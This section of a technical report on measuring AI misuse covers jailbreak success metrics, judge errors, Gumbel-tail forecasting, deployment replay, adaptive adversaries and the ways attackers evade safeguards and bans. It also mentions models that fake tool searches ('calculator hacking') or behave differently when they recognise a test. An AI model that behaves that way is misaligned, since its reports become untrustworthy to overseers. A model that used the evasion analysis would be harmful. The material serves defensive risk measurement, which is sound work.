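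### How repetition multiplies a judge's mistakes

The judge described earlier, which wrongly scores one failure in 1,000 as a success, distorts ASR@N much more than it distorts a rate per attempt, because one false success is enough to mark a goal as reached. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 4.9% in 50 answers and over 99% in 5,000. On the invented service with the Beta distribution, these mistakes would raise the measured ASR@50 from 6.7% to 11.3%, and the measured ASR@5,000 from 37% to 99.6%.

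These mistakes can also imitate the exponential pattern. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of failures, the share of goals with no recorded success is the true unreached share multiplied by (1 − f)^N, or approximately

cN^(−α) × e^(−fN).

This is Halder and colleagues' formula with f in place of μ. They scored answers with an automated judge, so some of their exponential term could come from the judge's errors. Those errors would explain the difference between plain and attacked requests only if the judge made more errors on attacked requests.

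Automated judges have trouble with answers produced under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with 6,642 human labels, covering four open models and five attack methods, including simply repeating the request. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. Another judge had already flagged all the labelled answers as harmful, but by the study's counts people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. Attacks that generate thousands of answers and keep the most harmful-looking one benefited most from such errors. Because people labelled only flagged answers, the study cannot show how many real successes the flagging judge missed.

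The choice of judge made an even larger difference in Biroli's experiments. Two judges scored the same 12 million answers, and the first flagged 4.4% as unsafe while the second flagged 0.3%. In a blind human audit of 500 answers from a related run, 14% of the answers flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. On the 20 prompts hardest to jailbreak, almost all of the first judge's flags were false. People found only 2 harmful answers among 97 that it alone had flagged. It wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers to those prompts, so 100 attempts at one of them would produce at least one false success about three-quarters of the time. The hardest prompts determine where the curve bends, so the bend measured with this judge was partly due to its errors.

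The audit also suggests that both judges missed many harmful answers. People found 3 harmful answers among 96 that neither judge had flagged. At that rate, the 3.8 million unflagged answers in that run, out of 4 million in total, would include about 119,000 missed successes, roughly four times as many as the judges caught. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three cases, but even at a rate of 1%, the missed successes would outnumber the caught ones.

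Missed successes lower ASR@N less when an attack succeeds on the same goal many times, because the judge only has to detect one of those successes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared their automated scoring with 600 human labels and found that it missed 23.6% of real successes. If an attack succeeded three times on a goal and the misses were independent, the scoring would miss all three only about 1% of the time. If it succeeded just once, the chance of a miss would be the full 23.6%. Repeated attempts therefore tend to inflate ASR@N on hard goals, where false positives accumulate, while on easy goals repeated real successes offset the misses.

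*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the fraction of flagged answers that are truly harmful. This correction is reasonable for a per-attempt rate if the judge misses few successes. Correcting ASR@N takes more care, because a goal with 20 flagged answers is more likely to have a real success among them than a goal with one. The study also finds that evaluations are more reliable when they collect several flagged answers for each goal. With a few hundred goals, a developer can have people read the flagged answers for each goal until they confirm a real success or run out of answers.

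### What a red team should record

The most useful record of an attack test has one row per goal, showing the number of attempts, the number of successes and which attempt succeeded first. A developer can use those rows to calculate ASR@N for any N up to the number tested, fit a Beta distribution or an alternative, and see whether a few goals account for most successes. A developer can't do any of this with only an overall rate, such as 0.2%. The red team should also record its stopping rule, because a test that stops at the first success does not show how often the same attack would have worked again.

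With a fixed number of attempts, testing more goals can help more than making more attempts per goal. Feng and colleagues simulated a test with 10,000 total attempts and an average success rate of about 9%. They estimated α most precisely with around 10 attempts on each of 1,000 goals. That split would work poorly for the invented service, where only about 18 of the 1,000 goals would show any success. When success is rare, each goal needs more attempts. The goals should also resemble what real adversaries ask for, because the fitted α and β may change with the test set.

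The same record should include the judge's errors. A red team can measure them by having people label a random sample of answers for each attack, including answers the judge did not flag. It should report the judge's precision separately for goals the attack rarely reaches, because an average over all goals would hide the problem Biroli found.

The red team also needs to score how useful each answer would be to an attacker, because an answer can contain no refusal phrases and still be worthless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to a check for refusal phrases, but in 4 according to a judge that assessed content. The researchers read 50 answers selected from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Human labels can also fail to measure usefulness.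 In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model attempted to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

Timm and colleagues use a stricter standard. They count an answer as a success only if it complies with the request, addresses the attacker's actual goal, and contains at least half of the harmful details on a list prepared for that goal. Their human labellers were experienced red-teamers but not weapons specialists, so they checked whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was correct. For the most serious harms, the developer needs specialists to read a sample of the successes.

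Finally, the red team should log the time, money and computing power it spent, since the same number of attempts can take very different amounts of effort. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared an attack allowed up to 25 answers per goal with one allowed a single answer, and their success rates were 64% and 32%. When the researchers limited both to five answers, the first attack's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%, though the limit also cut the first attack from five parallel searches to one. Even then the effort was unequal, because the first attack also used the model to rewrite its requests and check the replies. Hours and dollars per success are also easier than attempts to compare with what a real attacker would be willing to spend before giving up.

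## Forecasting rare failures across all traffic

ASR@N describes repeated attempts at one goal, but a deployed model answers millions of different requests. A test of a few thousand will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Researchers have tried two ways to predict such failures before release. Tail extrapolation measures how close the model comes to failing on a small set of requests and extrapolates from the worst results to a much larger number of requests. Replay gives a new model the conversations users had with an older one and counts its failures.

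### Measures of rare failure

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues define a request's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. If a tester sends two requests once each, one with a p of 1% and the other with a p of one in a billion, both will probably look safe. Estimating p shows that the first is far more dangerous.

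They use p to define three risks for a model that will receive n requests. The worst-query risk is the highest p among them. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of requests whose p exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one request produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single request is dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a failure, the worst-query risk is 0.005%, but the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, is over 99%.

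Adversarial accounts on the invented service obtain about 1,000 successes a month, so the aggregate risk for prohibited help in general is practically 100% and therefore uninformative. The expected number of successes, which is the sum of the elicitation probabilities, is more useful. Aggregate risk becomes informative for rarer and more serious kinds of help. If the average elicitation probability for such help were one in a million over the month's 500,000 attempts, the aggregate risk would be 39%.

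### Fitting a line to the worst results

The extrapolation starts with m test requests. The developer estimates p for each and converts it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A p of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, 1% gives −1.53, 50% gives 0.37 and 90% gives 2.25.

Only the ten highest scores matter from here on. In a test of 1,000 requests, about one request in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. The developer plots the logarithm of these fractions against the scores and fits a straight line by least squares:

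log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the fraction of requests that score above ψ. To find the score that one request in n exceeds, the developer sets S to 1/n and solves for ψ:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)), which is the forecast of the worst-query risk for n requests. Suppose a test of 1,000 requests gives a = −5.76 and b = −16.1. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then adds 0.4 to the score:

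| One request in | Score on the line | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.8 | 11% |
| 1 million | −0.4 | 22% |

The test covers the first two rows, and the other three are extrapolated. Every request in the test had less than a 1% chance of success, but the developer should expect the worst of 100,000 requests to succeed about one time in nine.

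The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three shapes. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail in which log S falls in a straight line, so Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. They expect this shape because picking the worst of n requests resembles optimisation, and a language model's errors fall in a similarly regular way as its developer uses more computing power for training. This is only an analogy, so the case for the method rests on how well it predicts.

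### How accurate the forecasts were

To test it, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents, and had a language model write 100,000 requests for harmful information about each. They measured p on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and on the versions of both from before safety training. They used as few as 100 requests to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results, which they got by testing all the requests.

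The log-normal baseline fits a normal curve to all the scores in each test and calculates the expected maximum from that curve. It depends mostly on ordinary requests, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the most dangerous ones.

The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

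The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those outside the factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or more than 3,000-fold. Many of these errors may matter little in practice, since most of the probabilities were tiny. Forecasting one in a billion when the truth is one in a trillion is a thousandfold error, but a developer with 500,000 attempts a month would have little reason to worry at either rate.

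Predictions of behaviour frequency were better, typically off by a factor of six or seven, compared with several thousand for the baseline. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 330 for the baseline. Larger tests helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the baseline, probably because the ten highest scores in a larger test lie further into the tail.

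Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This is quick to calculate but misses every other wording that gives the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled 100 to 500 answers to each request and checked them for a key word. The average error for worst-query risk fell to a factor of about 1.5. Part of that improvement may come from the narrower range of probabilities, because 500 answers are too few to measure a p much below one in 500.

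### Measuring tiny probabilities cheaply

Sampling enough answers to estimate very small probabilities is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by

(probability of the answer under the real model) / (probability under the altered copy).

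A harmful answer that the copy is 1,000 times as likely to give as the real model counts as a thousandth of a success. Harmless answers count as zero. The average of these weights over all sampled answers estimates p for the real model.

This method gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling while needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer in 500 tries. The method requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it on their own models, but outside testers usually cannot.

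Small changes in wording had a very large effect. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the most effective rewording of one request raised the estimated p from about one in a million to 19%. A test that includes only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk, even if it covers the right subjects.

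The researchers then used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, with good results. This is easier than the task a developer faces, because rewordings of the same request could fall in both parts and the second part was little more than twice as large as the first.

### When the test lacks a dangerous kind of request

Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. They extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude.

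On the invented service, forecasting from a test of 1,000 attempts to all 500,000 is well within that range. But the test requests have to resemble attempts. A random sample of 1,000 requests from all 10 billion would contain 0.05 attempts on average, so its ten highest scores would almost certainly come from benign users.

Even a random sample of attempts can mislead. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, consider a rare kind of request that is much more dangerous than the others. If it makes up a fraction w of requests, the chance that it is missing from m test requests but present among n later ones is

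(1 − w)^m × [1 − (1 − w)^n].

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 on the invented service uses a method that works half the time. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen attempts has a 90% chance of missing the method entirely, while the month's traffic contains about 50 attempts that use it. The worst-query risk is then at least 50%, however low the forecast. Fitting a different curve to the ten highest scores would not help, because those scores contain no information about the missing method. A larger test would help, since by the rule of three, 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including the method at least once.

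Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. Using 44 prompts at a time, they forecast the highest probability in larger sets for eleven open models. The forecasts were too low for every model. At the set size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the actual probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the predicted one.

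These are worst cases from very small tests, and starting with an offensive word is very different from helping with a weapon. But they show that the 34% rate of underestimates may not hold elsewhere. The direction of the error is also hard to predict. In another analysis of WildChat, forecasts for a similar score were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores lie closer to a straight line, which makes the forecast more accurate. In a game of extracting a secret password from a small model through prompts, this reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. On toxic WildChat prompts, an earlier version of the training left the models unable to give usable replies, but a gentler version reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. A model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the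 score without becoming safer, so they suggest checking for this with measurements that the training never used.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer with an existing service can test a new model on real conversations instead of inventing requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. OpenAI picks random user messages from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to that point. The new model writes the next answer, and another model grades it. The fraction of answers that show a given behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

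The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine involve misconduct by the model, such as inventing the results of a tool.

Models rarely recognise replay as a test, which is an advantage over written tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For the conventional tests in the comparison, the figure was at least 98.9%. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so the test may underestimate its failure rate.

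Williams and colleagues first tested whether replay could predict if a behaviour would become more or less frequent. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to fail. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including smaller changes, replay was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

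Part of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from one category, extremism. The difficult prompts never produced extremist content, so they predicted no change in all three releases, which Williams and colleagues scored as wrong each time. Excluding extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10.

Replay also predicts the rates themselves, with a median error of 1.5-fold. Among the 20 behaviours, forecasts for those closest to misuse varied in accuracy. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for help with violent wrongdoing was 15.9 per 100,000 answers, which matched the real rate. For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 12.0 and the real rate was 11.4. For extremism, the forecast was 1.3 and the real rate was 4.6.

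The forecasts were furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the replay system and the live one. When the researchers removed those differences from the comparison, the largest remaining error for any behaviour was a factor of about 2.5.

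Replay's average score was slightly worse than that of a forecast that every rate would stay as it was with the previous model (p = 0.66 in a test of whether replay was better). Replay was closer to the truth on 11 of 20 behaviours. These included 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need a forecast for the rates that will change, but they don't know before release which ones those are. Relying on replay for every behaviour would have made the forecasts worse for several behaviours whose rates changed little.

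The mix of conversations also shifts over time. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although changes to the model's instructions during those weeks could also explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent traffic.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot read ChatGPT's private logs, so the OpenAI team repeated the forecasting exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

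These results are surprisingly good for conversations that date from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a separate account that covers two more models, reports that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within about a factor of eleven of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most connected with agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks. WildChat contains few such conversations.

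A public collection of conversations is a poor guide to the share of users who are adversarial, because its mix of users depends on how the collectors recruited them. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting their conversations be published. Of the 602,365 English conversations that Schwarzer and Niekum extracted, a fifth were marked as toxic or had set off OpenAI's moderation filter. That fraction may not hold for a service with private conversations, and someone planning a serious crime may not agree to have the conversation published.

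### Why replay says little about rare misuse

Suppose the developer of the invented service replays a random sample of 1 million requests with its new model. Attempts are 0.005% of requests, so the sample contains about 50. At a success rate of 0.2%, these produce 0.1 successes on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

The replay would have a more than 90% chance of finding no successful misuse, even though the service has 1,000 successes a month. If the new model doubled the success rate to 0.4%, the chance of finding any would still be only 18%. The developer would have to replay 30 million requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one success, and a billion to find about 100, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%.

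OpenAI acknowledges this limit and presents its replay method as a complement to red-teaming. It does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and the invented service's successes are 50 times rarer than that. Help with violent wrongdoing, which the study forecast well, was over a thousand times as common as those successes. None of the study's 20 behaviours is specifically about biological, chemical or cyber misuse.

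Grader errors make the problem worse. If the grader wrongly marks one in 100,000 harmless answers as a success, it will produce ten false successes in the sample, compared with an expected 0.1 real ones.

The traffic that OpenAI leaves out may also contain a disproportionate share of misuse. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded employees, enterprise customers, the coding product Codex, and the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. Many of these exclusions are justified, for privacy and other reasons. But a careful attacker may prefer a temporary chat, and someone running hundreds of automated attempts would probably use the API.

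If the excluded channels carried half of the invented service's requests and 80% of its attempts, a replay of 1 million requests from the remaining channels would contain 20 attempts instead of 50. The developer could not detect this shortfall from the replayed requests alone.

A replay also keeps the user's messages fixed. An attacker who wrote them for the old model may have exploited a weakness that the new one lacks, and would write something else if the new model refused. Williams and colleagues generate only the next answer in each conversation. In early experiments they found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns, but most of the behaviours they measured do not depend on a user's persistence.

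### Replaying suspicious requests more often

A developer can get far more information from the same number of replays by using stratified sampling, the method used earlier to audit accounts. The developer replays a larger share of suspicious requests than of others and weights each result by one over the request's chance of selection. Williams and colleagues suggest this for rare failures but have not yet tried it in their published forecasts.

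Online platforms use the same idea to estimate how much of their content breaks the rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which a risk score affects how likely an item is to be reviewed but is not used to judge whether it breaks the rules. The sampling becomes less efficient if the scores are very uneven, because a few results can then have most of the total weight in the estimate.

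Suppose the developer of the invented service sorts the month's requests with the request classifier from earlier, then replays 900,000 flagged requests and 100,000 others:

| | Flagged requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the month | 10.5 million | 9.99 billion |
| Attempts among them | 475,000 | 25,000 |
| Requests replayed | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected attempts in the replay | 40,800 | 0.25 |
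| Expected successes at 0.2% | 82 | 0.0005 |
| Weight of each success | 11.6 | 99,900 |

The flagged group alone would give an estimate of about 950 successes a month, with a standard error of about 105. A uniform sample of the same size would probably have contained none. The grader's mistakes would also be manageable, because at one false success per 100,000 answers it would add only about ten to the 82 real ones, and people could read them all.

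The estimate is much weaker for attempts that the classifier misses. If the developer checked 100,000 unflagged requests and found no successes, the monthly total in that group could still be as high as roughly 300,000. This matters if the attackers who evade the classifier are also better at getting answers. Suppose flagged attempts succeed 0.1% of the time and unflagged ones 2.1%. The average is still 0.2% and the total is still 1,000, but 525 of those successes come from unflagged requests, so the developer would estimate only about 475.

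Weighting cannot correct for excluded traffic, and old conversations will also lack requests that nobody had a reason to make. If a new model can operate a computer and the old one could not, past users will not have asked for the kinds of misuse this makes possible. Williams and colleagues warn that even stratified sampling would not be enough for such risks.

### Choosing between the methods

Tail extrapolation and replay are good at different things, and neither one predicts what attackers will do after they have studied a new model.

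| Question | Tail extrapolation | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| How common will a failure be in ordinary use? | Only if the test requests represent ordinary traffic | Yes, if it occurs at least once in about 200,000 messages |
| Will a known failure become more or less common? | Not tested for this | Usually right when the change is large |
| Will a new kind of failure appear? | No, because the developer must define the behaviour first | Yes, if it is common and old conversations can trigger it |
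| How dangerous is the worst of many similar requests? | Yes, often to within a factor of ten | No, unless the developer also estimates p for each request |
| How many attempts will succeed? | Only with a representative test and a separate estimate of the number of attempts | Only with stratified sampling, and mainly for attempts that look suspicious |
| What if attackers change their methods? | No | No |

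A developer could also combine stratified replay with extrapolation. The replay would supply about 40,800 real attempts, a more realistic test set than requests written by a model. The developer could estimate p for the most dangerous of these by importance sampling, then extrapolate to the month's 500,000 attempts. This is only a twelvefold extension, whereas Jones and colleagues tested extensions of several hundredfold. The forecast would still leave out attack methods that the classifier does not flag.

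Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the calculation after release and tracking the highest elicitation probability in recent traffic to measure how close the model is to a failure. Each update would include the newest attacks the developer had detected, so the forecast would depend less on requests written for an older model.

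## How adversaries respond to safeguards and bans

Tail extrapolation and replay both assume that attackers' behaviour stays fixed, but real attackers respond to a new safeguard. Some try more often, change their methods or open new accounts, while others move to another model or give up. An attacker who changes method, effort or target in response is called an adaptive adversary. Because these responses change the adversarial share, the number of attempts and the success rate together, a developer that updates only one of them will get a misleading forecast.

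### Why the factors move together

Suppose a new classifier halves every attacker's success rate on the invented service, which had 1,000 successes a month. The new total depends on what the attackers do next:

| Attackers' response | Attempts | Average success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 500,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| Everyone doubles their attempts | 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| A random half give up | 250,000 | 0.1% | 250 |
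| The 9,900 less active attackers give up | 250,000 | 0.18% | 450 |

The second row describes attackers who keep trying until they succeed. They need an average of 500 attempts at a success rate of 0.2% and 1,000 at 0.1%, so the classifier slows them down but doesn't stop them. An attacker who loses interest after one evening fits the first row better.

The last row uses the earlier example in which 100 capable accounts made half of all attempts. If everyone else leaves, the number of adversarial accounts falls by 99%, but successes fall only from 1,000 to 450. The average success rate is 0.18%, close to the original 0.2%, because the remaining attackers are those who succeed most often. A developer would greatly underestimate the classifier's effect on misuse by looking only at this average, and greatly overestimate it by looking only at the adversarial share.

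### Attackers as players in a game

Game theory offers a way to predict which response an attacker will choose. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, studied spam filters, which spammers had learned to fool by adding innocent words to their emails. They describe filtering as a game between two players. Classifier labels each item as malicious or innocent, and Adversary can alter malicious items before Classifier sees them. Each alteration has a cost, such as the spammer's time or a less persuasive advertisement. Adversary looks for the cheapest disguise that would get an item through, and uses it only if

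cost of the cheapest disguise < gain from getting through.

If a scammer expects to earn $50 from a blocked answer, a safeguard that raises the cost of getting it from $10 to $40 reduces the scammer's profit but doesn't stop the attempt. Raising the cost to $60 does. Attackers differ in how much they stand to gain, so fewer continue as the cost rises, but the decline may be very uneven, with many people giving up after the first inconvenience while a few with a great deal to gain carry on.

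Designers can adjust a classifier's rule to account for the disguises they expect adversaries to use. In spam experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, a filter designed this way could greatly outperform an ordinary one. But they assume that each player knows what the other stands to gain or lose, and they mostly study a single move by each side. Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues found this generally impossible to compute for realistic filters, and thought it unrealistic to assume that opponents play perfectly.

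Many statistical methods allow data to drift over time, as when users take up a new topic, but do not allow the drift to depend on the classifier itself. A developer that extrapolates last year's trend in attacks therefore assumes that its next safeguard will not affect the trend.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study a similar game about decisions such as school admission. One player, Jury, designs a classifier, and the other, Contestant, may change their input after learning about it. Contestant need not be malicious, which matters for an AI service because people with legitimate aims adapt too. A security tester whose requests a classifier keeps blocking may learn to reword them much as an attacker would, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Hardt and colleagues aim for classifiers that still work after people have adapted, and prove that finding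 even a nearly optimal one is computationally intractable when the costs of changing an input can take any form.

Keeping a safeguard's rules secret offers limited protection. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that people who do not know a rule try to learn it from its decisions and then game it. An attacker on an AI service can learn something from every refusal. Bans make probing riskier because each attempt could lose the attacker an account.

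### From hours of red-teaming to harm

Clymer and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI misuse, with time as the burden on attackers. Their uplift model estimates how much extra harm an AI model causes when attackers have to spend time getting around its safeguards. It covers misuse attempts lasting more than two weeks by novices with less than $30,000. The word "campaign" distinguishes these attempts from single requests.

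The developer first measures how long it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a campaign would need, and red-teamers try to get them answered. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

Bans would interrupt this test, so the developer only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. To decide how much time to add, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods the team cannot use. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to estimate E(r), the total time needed to evade safeguards for r requests. E(r) is a probability distribution because some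 people are faster than others.

Next, experts estimate two time-cost curves, which give the chance that a campaign succeeds after t days of work. One, p_none, applies in a world without the model. The other, p_pre, applies to a model without safeguards. If a novice would send Q requests a day to the unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards lengthen the same work by E(r), so the curve for the protected model satisfies

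p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The experts also estimate how long attackers are willing to keep going, as a distribution f(t), along with the number of campaigns per year, a, and the damage from a successful one, D. The uplift is the difference between the risk with the protected model and the risk without any model:

uplift = a × D × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt.

In a hypothetical example, a novice would send ten requests a week to an unprotected model. With safeguards, the novice also spends two days searching for jailbreaks and five days getting around a ban for every ten requests. Ten requests now take two weeks instead of one, so the chance of success after four months with safeguards equals the chance after two months without them.

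| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success with no model | Success with an unprotected model | Success with a protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 12 months | 10% | 10% | 40% | 18% |
| Weighted average | | 1.3% | 7.6% | 3.0% |

With 20 campaigns a year, the unprotected model would add 1.26 successes a year to the 0.26 that would happen anyway. The protected model would add 0.34, or about one every three years. The most persistent tenth of attackers account for 60% of the remaining successes, because delay has the most effect on attackers who give up quickly.

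If safeguards are strong enough, p_post can fall below p_none, which makes the uplift negative. An attacker would then do better to ignore the model, so the developer should correct the formula by using the larger of the two probabilities.

### Testing the model's assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and say openly that some are false, though they argue that a developer can choose inputs that err on the side of caution. The assumptions are:

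- a novice can succeed only by spending at least two weeks;
- the number of campaigns per year is fixed, and they start evenly through the year;
- campaigns are independent of one another;
- the model affects risk only by changing how much time the harm takes;
- attackers send a protected model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one;
- they want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

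Several of these assumptions exclude the responses that game theory predicts. One is that the number of campaigns is the same whether or not the model exists, but a model that makes success plausible may attract people who would otherwise never have tried. Another is that f(t), the distribution of time attackers are willing to spend, is the same in each scenario. If every attacker in the example doubled that time, their average chance of success with the protected model would return to 7.6%, just as doubling the number of attempts cancelled the effect of the new classifier on the invented service.

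The assumption of independence fails when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case, with campaigns starting at random times and all safeguards suddenly failing. Attackers who are partway through a campaign keep their progress. With the example parameters, risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, longer than the month the developer has allowed itself to respond. But they assume that the jailbreak does not change the number of campaigns or the spacing between them. If the news attracted many new attackers, risk would rise faster. The three months also depend on how long the harm takes to carry out. They say this kind of argument is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests.

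The model also depends on red-teamers being at least as able as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards, paying them more for greater success, and giving them no shares in the company. The red team can buy jailbreaks on black markets and tackle the requests in any order, starting with the easiest. With these precautions, the average red-teamer is likely to be better at evading safeguards than the average novice. The research nonprofit FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold.

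A high average is enough only if attackers work alone, because the best attacker matters more when they share methods. If ten red-teamers and 10,000 attackers had the same spread of ability, the chance that the most able person was on the red team would be 0.1%.

Attackers can also use AI. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of models, in which one model tried to jailbreak the other on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries at each. An attacking model's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Success fell sharply once the target's score was higher than the attacker's. A deployed model therefore becomes easier to attack as attackers get newer models, even if it and its safeguards stay the same. A human red team whose skills stay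 the same would miss this change. Panfilov and colleagues expect human testers to become less effective as targets improve, so the team might even report that each new model was safer than the last.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' capabilities with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097), so a developer should not assume that a more capable model will resist attacks better. AISI attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into safeguards. This finding is compatible with the trend reported by Panfilov and colleagues, who used attacks written by models and recorded the highest success rate against each target, while AISI averaged over attacks devised by people. But a forecast can rely on that trend only for attacks like those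 Panfilov and colleagues studied.

### What bans can do

In the uplift model, a ban costs an attacker time. If a harm requires many requests, a ban can do much more, because the developer has to catch the attacker only once. Let d be the chance that monitoring catches a harmful request, and k the number of requests the harm requires. If each request has the same independent chance of detection and a ban is immediate and permanent, then

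chance of finishing before a ban = (1 − d)^k.

With d at 5% and k at 100, an attacker has a 0.6% chance of getting through before being caught. A monitor that misses 95% of harmful requests can therefore still stop almost all attackers. But among 200 attackers, about one would get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%.

The result depends heavily on every attacker facing the same detection rate. Suppose 5% of attackers have found a method that lowers their chance of detection to 0.1% per request:

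| Requests the harm requires | Share who finish if all face 5% detection | Share who finish if one in 20 faces only 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 62% |
| 30 | 21% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| 300 | Almost none | 3.7% |

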